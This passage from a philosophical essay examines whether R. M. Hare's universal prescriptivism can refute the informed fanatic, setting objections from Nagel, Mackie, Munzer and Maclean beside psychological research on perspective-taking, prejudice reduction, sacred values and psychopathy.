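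Only an omniscient being could apply Brandt's test strictly, because there are always more facts to consider. Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore suggests counting the preferences we have reason to think a person would keep if he made full use of our own well-supported beliefs. This test is more practical but easier to abuse. As he remarks, people tend to regard their moral opponents as irrational when they see no way of settling the disagreement. A fanatic can therefore dismiss his victims' preferences as irrational, just as we can dismiss his.

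### Ideals that nobody will trade

All these difficulties arise even if an ideal has a definite strength, and the philosopher Paul Katsafanas gives us reason to doubt that fanatics' ideals do. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, he argues that fanatics adopt sacred values, which they need to treat as unconditional and unquestionable to preserve a kind of psychic unity. In his view, they feel that these values are threatened if other people do not widely accept them, and they identify with a group that shares them.

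A stronger preference can outweigh even a very strong one. If a man's preference for his ideal has a strength of 50, a preference of 51 will outweigh it. But someone who holds an ideal unconditionally will not let anything outweigh it, however many victims there are. No finite number can represent his attitude, and if we give his ideal infinite strength, it will always outweigh ordinary preferences.

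Heather Battaly thinks that a fanatic is obsessive about something and cares about it so much that this motivation outweighs his other strong ones. Katsafanas (2024), in *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, objects that this would make fanatics of a starving person who can think only of food and a parent completely absorbed in a child. He also separates fanaticism from the worth of the cause. John Brown, the American abolitionist, killed five supporters of slavery in 1856 and led the raid on the armory at Harpers Ferry in 1859. His cause was just, but Katsafanas sees signs that he was a fanatic. In Hare's weighing, the preferences of the people held in slavery would count heavily in Brown's favour, so his ideal might well prevail. Hare would then have no objection to the ideal, even if Brown would have held to it just as firmly if the balance of preferences had been against it.

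Hare could reply that refusing to compare two things does not make them incomparable. A chapter title in Katsafanas's *Philosophy of Devotion* (2022), "Resisting Comparison of Comparable Items", describes this refusal. For example, a man may say that nothing could outweigh his faith, yet divide his time and money between his church and his children. His choices suggest that his devotion has limits. Psychologists have run experiments on how firmly people hold such values, but some people might not give them up for any benefit.

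Hare could also say that victims have sacred values too. Suppose the heretic would rather die than renounce her beliefs, whatever anyone offered her. If the fanatic fully represents this to himself, he acquires a preference as unconditional as his ideal, so he can no longer claim that his ideal must win because he holds it unconditionally. But Hare cannot say that the heretic's preference wins either, because adding up the strengths of preferences gives no answer when both sides refuse every trade. This reply also doesn't cover the many victims who have no sacred value at stake, only an ordinary and very strong wish to live.

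A better reply uses Hare's two levels of thinking. In everyday life, he wants people to treat some principles as almost beyond question. Good parents, for example, do not consider what price they would accept for a child. An unconditional value may be useful at that level. In critical thinking, however, a person has to ask whether he should keep treating the value as unconditional, given what it does to others. A fanatic who refuses to ask this is impure, because he has not completed the reasoning Hare requires.

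This reply preserves Hare's claim that such people are impure, but it changes what is wrong with them. The fanatic may know everything about his victims. He may even want, as strongly as they do, not to suffer what they suffer if he were in their place. But he still will not weigh that preference against his ideal, and telling him more about their suffering gives him no reason to do so.

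## Does the argument make morality depend on psychology?

Much of Hare's case against the fanatic depends on what people are like: how many of them would die for an ideal, how strongly they hold it, and what happens to them when they imagine somebody else's pain. Critics complain that right and wrong should not depend on such things. The complaint combines four charges:

- Hare can say only that informed fanatics are rare, which is no answer to the rare one.
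- Knowing about suffering changes people's preferences only because of how human minds happen to work, so a different kind of mind would escape the argument.
- If preferences decide what is right, persecution is right wherever the persecutors care about it enough.
- If every fanatic who persists must have failed to imagine his victims' position, no evidence could ever count against Hare.

The charge about rarity damages Hare's 1963 theory much more than his later one. The other three charges still hold in some form, though the one about persecutors is more about which preferences should count than about psychology.

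### The rare fanatic

Hare began his chapter on fanaticism in *Freedom and Reason* by saying that "it would indeed be a scandal" if nobody could bring any arguments against a person who tramples on others for the sake of his ideals. But three chapters earlier he had said that reason can have a place in morals without a logical barrier against such people, so long as hardly anyone would knowingly choose to escape the argument as they do. Later in the book he allowed that some people might be fanatical enough to accept everything he had described in order to avoid miscegenation, but he added that "they are surely very few," a remark quoted in *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978).

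Whether this is good enough depends on what we want from a moral argument. A teacher deciding whether to reason with her pupils about racism can be content with an argument that works on nearly all of them. But the rarity of fanatics is irrelevant to whether the remaining fanatic is mistaken. Citing Robert Fullinwider's "Fanaticism and Hare's Moral Theory" (1977), Oliveira remarks that universal prescriptivism seems to lack logical arguments against the Nazi who would send his own family to the camp. Fullinwider's article came out four years before *Moral Thinking*, so it concerns Hare's earlier theory. Narveson (1978) defended Hare a year later in the same journal, *Ethics*, in *Liberalism, utilitarianism, and fanaticism*.

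Hare could answer that in every moral theory, what is right depends partly on facts. For example, whether it is wrong to give a child peanuts depends on whether she is allergic. As Munzer reports, Hare thought that nobody can prescribe rationally without looking at the facts, because acting on a prescription has consequences. A morality for human use must also suit human weaknesses. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books in 1982, agreed. He thought it much better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to consider it case by case, since they seldom know enough to calculate the results. Creatures who knew everything and were never tempted might need different rules, but that is no objection to ours.

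In 1963, however, Hare also relied on facts about the wrongdoer. Suppose two commanders run identical camps. One would be horrified to be sent to his own camp, and the other would consent to go. Their prisoners suffer the same things and want equally badly to be free. Hare could refute the first commander but not the second, and the only difference between them is how they feel about their own deaths. It is strange for the case against the camps to depend on those feelings, which have nothing to do with the prisoners.

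Hare's 1981 argument removes this difference. Both commanders have to take on the same preferences from the same prisoners, and Hare's method gives both the same verdict. If conditional reflection holds, Hare can answer informed fanatics even if they are common, and he needs them to be rare only to reassure us that their ideals will seldom win.

Hare still appealed to people as they are when he defended morality against the amoralist. In his reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection, he argues that even a person who cared only about his own interests would do well to acquire moral habits, since the easiest way to seem upright is to be upright. He adds that this holds for ordinary humans, but not for "impossibly clever devils" or in every logically possible world.

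Mackie doubted that it holds even for all ordinary humans. Someone who cared only about the interests of a child born into a slave-owning aristocracy would teach him to be a well-behaved slave owner who treats his slaves reasonably well, not to want reform. Hare answered that if reform were a real possibility, the society must already be unstable, and its more fortunate members would probably gain from a more stable and equal one. This may be true, but it gives a slave owner in a secure society no reason to change anything.

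Hare could not use this defence against the fanatic in any case. It appeals to self-interest, and a fanatic who would die for his ideal has already put that aside.

### A mind built differently

The 1981 argument thus avoids the objection about rarity only if conditional reflection is more than a regularity in human psychology. In his reply to Mackie, Hare illustrates the principle with burning at the stake, saying that if he fully knows what that is like, he will want to avoid it as much as the person being burned does.

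Nearly all of us would want to avoid being burned. But imagine a creature that hates pain while it lasts and is indifferent to any pain it is not feeling. It was burned last week, remembers the pain perfectly, and can describe it and tell us that it was worse than breaking a leg. Yet it does not care whether it is burned again tomorrow, or whether it would be burned if it were in someone else's position. If the principle of conditional reflection describes only how human minds work, this creature is an exception, and Hare's argument does not apply to it. If the principle is a conceptual truth, the creature does not really know what being burned is like, which is hard to believe.

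Perhaps reasoning could supply the missing concern. Peter Singer argued for something like this in *The Expanding Circle*, which Mackie and Hare discuss in Frey's collection. According to Singer, natural selection favoured animals that helped their relatives and others that returned the help. It also favoured the ability to reason, because reasoning is useful. But creatures that can reason find it hard to stop at an arbitrary point. People who learned to count sheep went on to develop higher mathematics, which did nothing for their survival. In the same way, people who already cared about their own group came to see that they had no good reason to limit their concern to it.

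Hare found this promising, and suggested that the moral language we reason in pushes us in the same direction. Mackie thought Singer had overlooked a gap between helping those who help us and pure benevolence. He held that the two differ in kind, and that avoiding arbitrary limits is not enough to take us from one to the other. He was also unimpressed by Singer's example of blood donors, since giving blood is such a small sacrifice.

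Even if Singer is right about human history, reasoning can extend only a concern that someone already has. The creature that ignores absent pain has no such concern. A fanatic does have a concern, but it is for his ideal, and he can extend that consistently too, as the Nazi does when he refuses to stop at an arbitrary point and applies his principle to himself and his family.

A mind could also escape Hare's conclusion without lacking any human feeling. Nagel considers a libertarian who opposes taxing people to support poor single mothers and a socialist who favours it. Both can universalize their judgements. The libertarian thinks it would be wrong to tax others for his benefit even if he were a poor mother or her child, and the socialist favours taxing the rich whoever they are. On Hare's theory, they can disagree only because they differ about the non-moral facts or because one of them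 has made a logical mistake. Nagel finds this incredible. He thinks they disagree about morality itself, and that Hare had smuggled a moral intuition into his analysis of moral words. The intuition that nobody should prefer his own lesser good to someone else's greater good is respectable, but some people do not share it.

Nagel objects to two steps in Hare's argument. Hare first moves from what a person would want for themselves in each position to what they want to happen universally, although there is more than one way to combine those wants. He then moves from what they want universally to what they are prepared to prescribe. But someone might decide what to prescribe by asking what anyone in that situation would have reason to do, and might conclude that people have reason to give extra weight to their own concerns. Nagel does not discuss fanatics, but his objection helps them, because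 a fanatic could acquire all his victims' preferences about the imagined cases and still deny that adding up preferences is the way to decide what ought to happen.

Such a person might instead, to use Munzer's example, judge actions by whether they are acceptable to God. Suppose a believer who uses this standard thinks that heretics ought to burn, and that he ought to burn too if he becomes one. He knows how much he would hate it, but he does not judge actions by what anyone wants. Hare would say that the believer is expressing a preference that people do what God accepts. Munzer anticipates this reply and insists that the standard is what God can accept, not a human preference for acting accordingly. He sees nothing in universalizability or prescriptivity that compels the believer to use human preferences instead.

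As a last resort, Hare says that people who reason in these other ways are not asking moral questions. He compares them to someone who says that all the books on a shelf are blue but means all except one. Such a person is free to use "all" this way if he warns us, but he is no longer talking about what we were talking about. Mackie asks why the analysis of our existing concepts should constrain anyone who has a coherent alternative. He had already argued in *Ethics* (1977), which Oliveira cites on this point, that even people who adopt the language and methods of morality do not thereby commit themselves to giving everyone's preferences equal weight.

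So this charge survives. If the principle of conditional reflection is a requirement of rationality, as Rabinowicz suggested, Hare might call a mind that doesn't conform to it irrational. But Rabinowicz took the principle to express self-concern, so Hare would still have to show why a mind without any self-concern ought to acquire some.

### Persecutors who care enough

Even for human beings who reason exactly as Hare recommends, the right action depends on what everyone happens to prefer. This is not a fault in itself, because a moral theory that ignored people's psychology would get some cases wrong. For example, a boxer does nothing wrong when he hits his opponent in the ring, but he commits an assault if he hits a stranger on the bus. The difference depends largely on what the other person has agreed to and wants.

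The trouble is that Hare also counts the persecutor's wish to harm someone as a reason for the harm. If enough people share even a mild wish to be rid of a small sect, their preferences can outweigh its members' wish to live.

Maclean has an example in which nobody is malicious. Seven sailors are stranded on a barren island with plenty of water but no food. The ship's doctor proposes that they kill and eat one of them so that the other six survive until a patrol boat calls in a few months. The captain objects that this would be murder. On Hare's method, the answer depends on how strongly the men feel. If the captain and his supporters are passionate enough, it would be wrong to kill the sailor, even though all seven will then starve. If they feel a little less strongly, it would be right. The doctor and the captain would both be baffled to hear this, because they were arguing about whether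 saving six lives can justify a murder, and neither thought the answer depended on how strongly the captain felt.

Hare sometimes defends such results, as he did with the fanatical doctor, by saying that they minimize suffering. Maclean objects that he uses "suffering" in two senses. When we say we ought to relieve suffering, we mean things such as pain, hunger, disease and oppression, but Hare's method minimizes suffering only if the word covers the frustration of any desire. She thinks it would be a bad joke to ask us to relieve what Nazis "suffer" because Jews exist.

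Her objection is sound. If a persecutor's anguish is real, it is a reason to help him, perhaps by treating it. But many persecutors feel none. They simply want something they don't have, and calling this suffering makes it seem more like their victims' situation than it is.

Hare also relied on guesses about what people could come to prefer. Munzer discusses Romans who enjoy watching gladiators kill each other more than anything else they could be doing, while the gladiators regard it as a job and have no strong objection. Hare said that the right thing would have been to put on chariot races or football games, since modern experience shows that these can be just as exciting. Munzer replies that this is evidence only about modern crowds, and that for all we know, football would have appealed to those Romans about as much as lawn bowling appeals to most of us. Changing people's tastes also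 takes time and money, which the Romans might have preferred to spend on something else. If so, Hare would have to approve of the games.

Hare could still say that examples like these are unrealistic. Nagel thinks it very unlikely that Hare's utilitarianism would justify obvious atrocities in practice, but he doubts that it correctly explains why they are wrong. He finds it implausible that our repugnance at betraying a friend is only a product of a generally useful upbringing. The same doubt applies to persecution. Suppose that in the real world the preferences for it never outweigh those against it. Hare could then always say that persecution is wrong, but he would have to tell a survivor that it was wrong because her persecutors' preferences were not strong enough to outweigh the preferences against it.

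Mackie's theory of rights would avoid that answer. He starts with everyone's vague right to "a fair go", and makes it more definite by giving everyone rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. When these conflict, a compromise should not infringe one person's rights more than another's. A persecutor gains nothing by feeling more strongly. Hare replied, in Frey's collection, that he could hardly see how Mackie's view differed from his own, since he too gave everyone a right to equal concern and would use critical thinking to select the other rights. But Hare selects those rights because they satisfy preferences, so enough opposing preferences can override them, and Mackie wanted to rule that out.

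Mackie's solution has a drawback. He believed that people invent right and wrong, so his basic rights are principles that we adopt after reflecting on the alternatives, and a fanatic can reflect and adopt others. Mackie also suggested that moral thinking might consist of real negotiation between groups with different traditions, and conceded that realistic rules for this would have to take some account of each side's bargaining strength. This second proposal makes a small sect safer from people who hate it intensely but more exposed to powerful people, because a sect with no army and no money has little to bargain with. Hare asked what could constrain such negotiations other than his own rule that each side must be able to accept the outcome whichever role it occupied, and Mackie had no good answer.

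### What a Kantian or a realist would say

A Kantian would tell the camp commander that neither his feelings nor his power matters. One of Immanuel Kant's formulations of the moral law requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The commander treats his prisoners merely as a means to a better society. If he would consent to die in the camp himself, he is ready to treat himself the same way, but this does not excuse what he does to them.

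According to *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic*, Hare adopted Kant's demand for universality but scrupulously avoided the more speculative parts of his ethics, including the notion that moral agents are ends in themselves. The article quotes an earlier advocate of a more down-to-earth Kant, John Stuart Mill, who thought Kant's principle made sense only if it meant following rules that all rational beings might adopt "with benefit to their collective interest". But universality alone does not stop a fanatic who accepts his principle even when it applies to himself, and the collective interest may favour his principle if he has enough supporters.

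The Kantian, who holds the stronger principle, must explain what gives people this special standing. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* describes Kant's morality as a set of ideal relationships that go so far beyond mutual accommodation and self-interest that they hint at a life after death. A Kantian who wants less metaphysics might argue that anyone who pursues a goal must value his own capacity to choose goals, and so must value the same capacity in others. But the fanatic may reply that his own choices have value only when they serve the ideal. The Kantian also has to side with the captain on the island, which means that six more people die, though not everyone will think this a defect.

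A moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of what anyone wants, would tell the commander that his ideal is false. The realist would say the same about the rare fanatic and the creature without self-concern, however many persecutors there were and however strong their feelings. But the realist has to explain how we know such facts. As Oliveira points out, the fanatic may be a realist too, and may claim that the facts support his ideal. Hare thought that a philosopher who appeals to moral intuitions has "nothing to appeal to but the feelings".

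Munzer thinks we can do better than that. He distinguishes a crude appeal to whatever we happen to feel from an appeal to intuitions we have first checked for bias, prejudice and false belief. John Rawls, for example, goes back and forth between general principles and considered judgements, revising each until they fit. Munzer suggests that after some such procedure, virtually all his readers would heavily discount the Roman crowd's wish to see gladiators die. He does not insist that there are objective moral truths, but a realist could use his method to look for them.

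A pure fanatic, who has no false beliefs about the facts and makes no exception in his own favour, might keep his ideal even after removing every intuition that depends on ignorance or self-interest. Munzer also admits that our own intuitions can mislead us. Many people have had the intuition that we should discount the sexual preferences of homosexuals, and in that case Hare's refusal to judge preferences by their content looks like an advantage.

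Maclean accepts that philosophy cannot provide an ultimate defence against fanaticism. She thinks we give moral reasons by appealing to moral ideas such as murder, loyalty or honesty, and that good reasons can support opposing judgements. She imagines a man who can rescue only one of two people from a burning building, a leading cancer researcher or the researcher's cleaner, who is the rescuer's mother. People might disagree about whom he should save, and all their answers could be rational.

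It does not follow that all answers are equally good, and Maclean readily calls the Nazi's ideal repugnant. She denies only that philosophers can show it to be a mistake in reasoning. Hare would have thought this scandalous in 1963, but he had no proof against the rare fanatic then either, and the people who resisted the Nazis did not need one.

### How could anyone tell?

Hare's claim that real fanatics are impure is a claim about actual people. It implies, for instance, that a commander who persists in his ideal when his prisoners' preferences outweigh it has made some mistake. If his logic and facts are correct, he must have failed to represent to himself what he is doing to them. We would normally want evidence for this. If our only evidence is that he persists, the claim cannot be refuted, but we learn nothing new about him from it.

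Hare regarded conditional reflection as a conceptual truth, like the truth that all bachelors are unmarried, and we don't test such truths by experiment. But we can check whether a particular man is a bachelor by looking for a marriage certificate. To check whether the commander fully represents his prisoners' suffering, we would need comparable evidence other than the preference that Hare expects him to acquire.

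We could test the commander's accuracy by asking him to rank twenty hardships of camp life from bad to worst and comparing his answers with the prisoners'. We could also ask him what they would give up for an extra meal or a letter from home. Similarly, we can test whether someone sees red by having him sort coloured cards, without asking whether he likes the colour. His past might also be relevant, since a commander who was once a prisoner in a similar camp has at least had the chance to learn what it is like.

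We could also find out what he would give up to avoid the same treatment himself. If he would give up almost anything, he has a strong preference about his own case. He may not be thinking of himself with the prisoners' beliefs and attachments, so this is not quite the preference Hare's principle requires. But it would be odd to say he does not understand how bad the camp is. His mistake, if he makes one, probably comes later, when he fails to treat their case as he treats his own. If he would give up nothing, the test is less helpful, because we cannot tell whether he fails to grasp the suffering or does not mind the prospect.

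Suppose the commander has been a prisoner, ranks the hardships exactly as his prisoners do, and predicts their choices perfectly. He says he would not mind going through it again in their place, and we have no reason to think he is lying. By any ordinary standard, he knows what he is doing to them. Hare can accept him as a counterexample or say that his knowledge is still incomplete. But if the only thing Hare can say the commander lacks is the matching preference, Hare has assumed what he was trying to establish.

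Hare also cannot rely on the sense of "know" that moral thinking demands. If knowing in that sense includes caring, he has assumed his conclusion, and he needs a separate reason to demand such knowledge. In his reply to Mackie in Frey's collection, he says that if we did not fully know what it is like to be the other person, our moral thinking "could be faulted for incompleteness of information". But the commander does not lack information. We may think something is terribly wrong with him, but more facts would not correct it.

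A different problem is that perhaps nobody has ever had such full knowledge. Mackie argued that no human being could know what it is really like to be each of the many people a moral principle affects, though he allowed that we might imagine ourselves in the place of a few people well enough to test a single action. Hare agreed that only God or an archangel could do critical thinking perfectly. But if everyone lacks full knowledge, so do the commander's opponents. Most of them have never been in a camp, and some may know much less about it than he does. His incomplete knowledge therefore cannot by itself explain why he is a fanatic and they are not.

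Hare would do better to claim that people's commitment to their ideals weakens as they more accurately represent what their victims go through. To test this, we would first measure how accurately people understand the victims' situation, without asking about their ideals. Then we would see whether people who understand it better, or whose understanding improves over time, are less willing to act on their ideals. We would also have to check that they had not been less committed from the start. If understanding made no difference, Hare could still say what an archangel would do, but he would have no grounds for saying that actual fanatics lack imagination. If it did make a difference, he would have evidence of a tendency that allows exceptions, which is less than he claimed in 1981 and close to what he had supposed in 1963.

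## Do people who know their victims' suffering give up their ideals?

Psychologists have studied Hare's claim about real fanatics only piecemeal. They have asked students to imagine strangers' troubles, sent canvassers to talk with prejudiced voters, proposed peace deals to people on both sides of a conflict, and scanned the brains of psychopathic prisoners.

A radio interview or a doorstep conversation can't give anyone full representation in Hare's sense, so this evidence cannot refute conditional reflection. But it can count for or against the claim that actual fanatics keep their ideals because they lack imagination.

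### Imagining a stranger's misfortune

Much of the research uses a method that the psychologist C. Daniel Batson popularized. In *Perspective-Taking* (1997), Batson, Early and Salvarani played undergraduates a made-up radio interview with a person in serious need. They told some students to imagine how the person felt, some to imagine how they themselves would feel in that situation, and some to stay objective and detached. Both kinds of imagining led to more empathic concern (sympathy and compassion) than staying detached did. Students who imagined themselves in the situation also felt more distress of their own.

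Hare asks a person to suppose that he is in the victim's position with the victim's desires, which is not quite what either instruction asks. Someone who imagines how he would feel may bring his own desires along. Schwitzgebel (2025) calls this the Cherry Pie Problem in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*. A host who loves cherry pie would want it in his guest's place, but that is not a good reason to serve it to a guest who hates it. A Nazi makes the same mistake if he pictures himself entering the camp as a convinced Nazi.

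Batson's comparison also leaves it unclear whether imagining raised the students' concern or detachment lowered it. Finding out requires another group that gets no special instructions. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including some with such a group. People who tried to stay detached reported 0.45 standard deviations less concern than people given no special instructions. People who tried to imagine the other person's feelings reported only 0.08 standard deviations more concern than the uninstructed group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most corrections for unpublished results gave similar estimates. Only three studies compared people who imagined themselves in the other person's situation with people given no special instructions, too few for a separate analysis.

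People who learn of a stranger's distress seem to feel concern without being told to, and to feel less of it when they try to stay detached. This gives Hare some support. If a camp official has trained himself to be detached, it may take effort for him to stay indifferent, and his concern might return if he stopped trying. But most of the participants were college students in North America or Western Europe, and they had no ideal that required the stranger to suffer. They also reported what they felt, which doesn't necessarily show what they would give up.

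In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested whether imagining another person's position changes how people treat that person. In their first experiment, participants divided a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and another person. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make their decisions fairer, but imagining the other's feelings made them more likely to give the other person the pleasant task outright. In the second experiment, participants could keep an arrangement that gave them a large benefit and the other person nothing, or change it so that both received a moderate benefit. Imagining themselves in the other's place did lead more of these participants to share.

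The first result damages Hare's view less than it seems to, because if both people want the pleasant task about equally, their preferences add up to a tie, and a participant who understands the other perfectly still has no reason to give way. The second experiment is closer to the cases Hare cares about, because one person stands to get nothing, but the participant gave up only part of a benefit that an experimenter had just given him.

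People who feel empathy for one member of a despised group may also help the rest. *Empathy, attitudes, and action*, by Batson, Chang and colleagues, had undergraduates listen to an interview with a convicted heroin addict and dealer, then asked them how to allocate student funds. The results suggested that those who felt empathy for him were more willing to support an agency that helps drug addicts. A single victim might move a fanatic too, but the students held no creed that required them to resist the feeling.

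Schwitzgebel doubts that imagining oneself in another's place is the best way to get people to care. He and his colleagues showed each online participant one of ninety arguments for giving to charity, then let them donate part of a possible $10 bonus. Eight arguments asked readers to take another perspective, and their readers gave $3.29 on average, compared with $3.43 for the others. Six arguments started from concern for somebody close, for instance by asking what readers would pay to save their own child's sight. Their readers gave $3.86 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest, though a coder identified these six arguments only after the experiment.

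Schwitzgebel traces this second approach to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who advised a king who had bound and killed the people of a state he invaded. The king had also once spared an ox because he couldn't bear its frightened look, and Mengzi urged him to extend the same kindness to his subjects. Hare's argument begins instead with what a person wants for himself. If people are more easily moved by thoughts of their children, that doesn't affect the argument's logic, but it might weaken Hare's prediction that imagination will reform most fanatics.

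### Imagining an opponent

The strangers in these experiments were in need and posed no threat. A fanatic usually sees his victims as enemies, and thinking about an enemy's point of view can have the opposite effect.

Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, studied groups dividing a limited resource. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half of the participants judged only what share would be fair for them to take, while the others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. Those who considered the others said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), the same researchers suggest that thinking about others leads people to expect selfishness and act selfishly in return, particularly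 when they are competing.

These participants had considered what their rivals would think and do, not what they would suffer, so Hare could fairly say that they had attended to the wrong thing. But a fanatic who tries Hare's exercise may well make the same mistake. If he asks himself what he would want in his victims' place, revenge is one of the first answers that will occur to him, and believing that his victims want revenge gives him a reason to strike harder.

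He may also get the answer wrong. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether trying to adopt another person's perspective helps people understand that person. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, spot lies and fake smiles, and predict their partners' tastes. About two thirds of the 336 people in a preliminary survey expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy. The researchers found no consistent improvement and, if anything, a slight decline, although participants sometimes became more confident. In the last experiment, people who talked to the other person did become more accurate.

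Hare had warned that imagination is a common source of error, so the finding would not have surprised him, but it matters more for his practical advice. A fanatic who tries hard to imagine his victims' lives on his own may become more confident without becoming better informed. To know what they want, he has to ask them, and fanatical movements often forbid such conversations.

### Conversations on the doorstep

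In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers offered only arguments, which had no effect. Others made the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging anything the voters said. These conversations reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers could still detect the change at least four months later.

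An effect of this size would move a voter from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile. It could come from many people changing slightly or a few changing a great deal. The second possibility would interest Hare more, but we can't tell from an average which one occurred.

Reviews of similar work disagree about how large an effect to expect. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?*, a meta-analysis of field experiments with 7,522 participants, found an average improvement in attitudes of 0.37 standard deviations, and suggests that perspective-taking may do better than contact between groups. But such averages can be misleading. *Has intergroup contact delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) describes an earlier review of 27 contact experiments in which the overall effect was 0.39, but the three experiments with preregistered analysis plans averaged only 0.016. *One Size Might Not Fit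 All* (2026) reports that psychological interventions between groups often have limited effects, and attributes this to researchers treating all participants alike.

Kalla and Broockman's experiments are more trustworthy, because they were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance. They offer Hare modest support, since stories changed minds where arguments alone did not. But a voter who opposes benefits for immigrants has rarely built his life around that view, and he loses little by softening it during a ten-minute talk with a friendly visitor. A committed persecutor might have to admit that he has done something terrible, so he has strong reason to avoid hearing the story.

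### Peace deals and sacred values

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people with far stronger commitments. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, they surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They asked whether people would ever accept a compromise on certain issues, however great the benefit to their own side. Forty-six per cent of the settlers said they would never give up part of the Land of Israel. Over half of the students and roughly four fifths of the refugees also ruled out any compromise on the issues put to them, such as the refugees' right to return.

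Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For the settlers, for example, one set of deals looked like this:

- In the basic version, Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and there are two states.
- In the version with an incentive, the United States also pays Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years.
- In the symbolic version, the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

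As a negotiator would expect, the incentive softened opposition among people who opposed compromise but did not treat the issue as sacred. Among the absolutists, who did treat it as sacred, the incentive increased anger and support for violence, even when it was a life of peace and prosperity.

The symbolic version had the opposite effect. It cut the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence to about a quarter. It also roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack, and the odds that absolutist students would react to the deal with intense anger or disgust. Participants did not think these concessions made peace more likely to succeed.

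This seems to count against Hare's treatment of ideals as preferences with a certain strength, because on that view adding a benefit to a compromise should never make someone less willing to accept it. Hare can answer that a settler may want to keep the land and also want not to be a person who sells it, and that the offer of money makes the second preference relevant. His theory can count both. But then an outsider can't work out how strong an ideal is from what people would accept in exchange for it, because the offer itself changes what they want.

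None of the deals involved thinking about what the other side suffered, so the experiment does not test the effect of imagination. It suggests a different way for opposition to soften. Hare expected a fanatic to relent once he understood his victims, whereas these participants became less hostile when their adversaries acknowledged *them* or gave up something sacred. In one symbolic deal, for example, Israel would apologize for all the wrongs done to the Palestinian people. The participants felt less rage at a particular deal but kept their ideals.

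Other work by this research group bears on Hare's 1963 guess that very few people would knowingly accept death for an ideal. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran 2025) reviews studies of "devoted actors", people who hold a value sacred and feel that their identity has merged with a group's. In a survey of Gaza after fifteen months of war, about a fifth of the population were devoted actors whose sacred value was the rule of Islamic law. In Spain, 12% were devoted actors for democracy, and only after the researchers had reminded them of terrorist threats. In Taiwan, 49% of 613 reservists, first responders and others likely to face an invasion were devoted actors for democracy.

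The survey respondents stated what they were willing to sacrifice, and some would no doubt act differently when the time came. Most are also not fanatics in Hare's sense. A Taiwanese nurse who would die defending an elected government, for example, is not overriding anyone's interests. Still, if the surveys are even roughly right, readiness to die for an ideal is too common, particularly among people under attack, for Hare to treat it as an oddity.

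Such commitments can also last. In a study of 35 Spanish prisons, convicted jihadists remained as attached to their group and its values as when they were sentenced, on average nearly five years earlier, while members of violent gangs grew less attached to theirs. In related studies, the researchers asked the most devoted participants to choose between their group and a value it had abandoned. They chose the value, as Hare's fanatic would.

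Evidence on whether other people can influence such commitments is mixed. Atran lists resistance to social influence among the marks of a sacred value. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a brain-imaging study of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. While participants rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values, they showed less activity in regions that earlier work had linked to calculating costs. But part of one of these regions became active when they saw that their peers had given different ratings, at least in participants who were sensitive to peer influence. The researchers infer that peers could make people more flexible in how they defend their values. However, activity in a brain region is weak evidence of a change of mind, and the participants learned about their peers' ratings but were told nothing about victims.

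Knowing about suffering can strengthen a commitment if the suffering is on one's own side. Katsafanas quotes William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, who told Parliament in 1816 that if it was fanatical "to be feelingly alive to the sufferings of my fellow-creatures", he was incurable. His cause was just, but recruiters for unjust causes also tell stories of murdered children and ruined villages, many of them true. A young man who takes in these stories may represent those victims' suffering very well and become more willing to kill because of it. Hare's argument requires him to represent everyone his ideal affects. Until he does, learning more may take him further from the conclusion Hare expected.

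### Understanding without being moved

People with psychopathy seem to show that someone can understand suffering and not care about it. In *Empathy*, Zaki (2016) distinguishes sharing another person's experience from working out what that person thinks and feels (mentalizing). He associates psychopathy with a problem in sharing, not in mentalizing. A confidence trickster needs to know what his victims hope for and fear, and can use this knowledge to rob them.

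Jean Decety and colleagues studied this difference in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013). They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The most psychopathic prisoners' brains responded much as other people's do when they imagined themselves in pain. But their response was unusual, and weaker in areas connected with emotion, when they imagined someone else in pain.

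This fits Hare's theory better than one might expect. These prisoners apparently do react to the thought of their own pain. If they go on to harm others, they may be like the torturer who has no sympathy for his victim and never asks what he ought to do. They would then be amoralists, not counterexamples to conditional reflection.

The comparison is imperfect, because a prisoner who pictures his own hand in a closing door has not imagined being another person with that person's desires. Many psychopaths are also reckless about their own future, and clinicians look for impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals when they diagnose the condition. Someone who knows what prison is like and does nothing to avoid going back would be a difficult case for Hare, since he may lack the self-concern that conditional reflection seems to depend on.

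Psychopaths are unlikely to be fanatics, because someone who cares little for anyone else and can't keep to a plan is unlikely to give his life for a vision of society. The devoted actors in Atran's surveys are intensely attached to their comrades and their cause. If they are unmoved by their victims, it is probably not because they can't feel for others.

### Himmler at Posen

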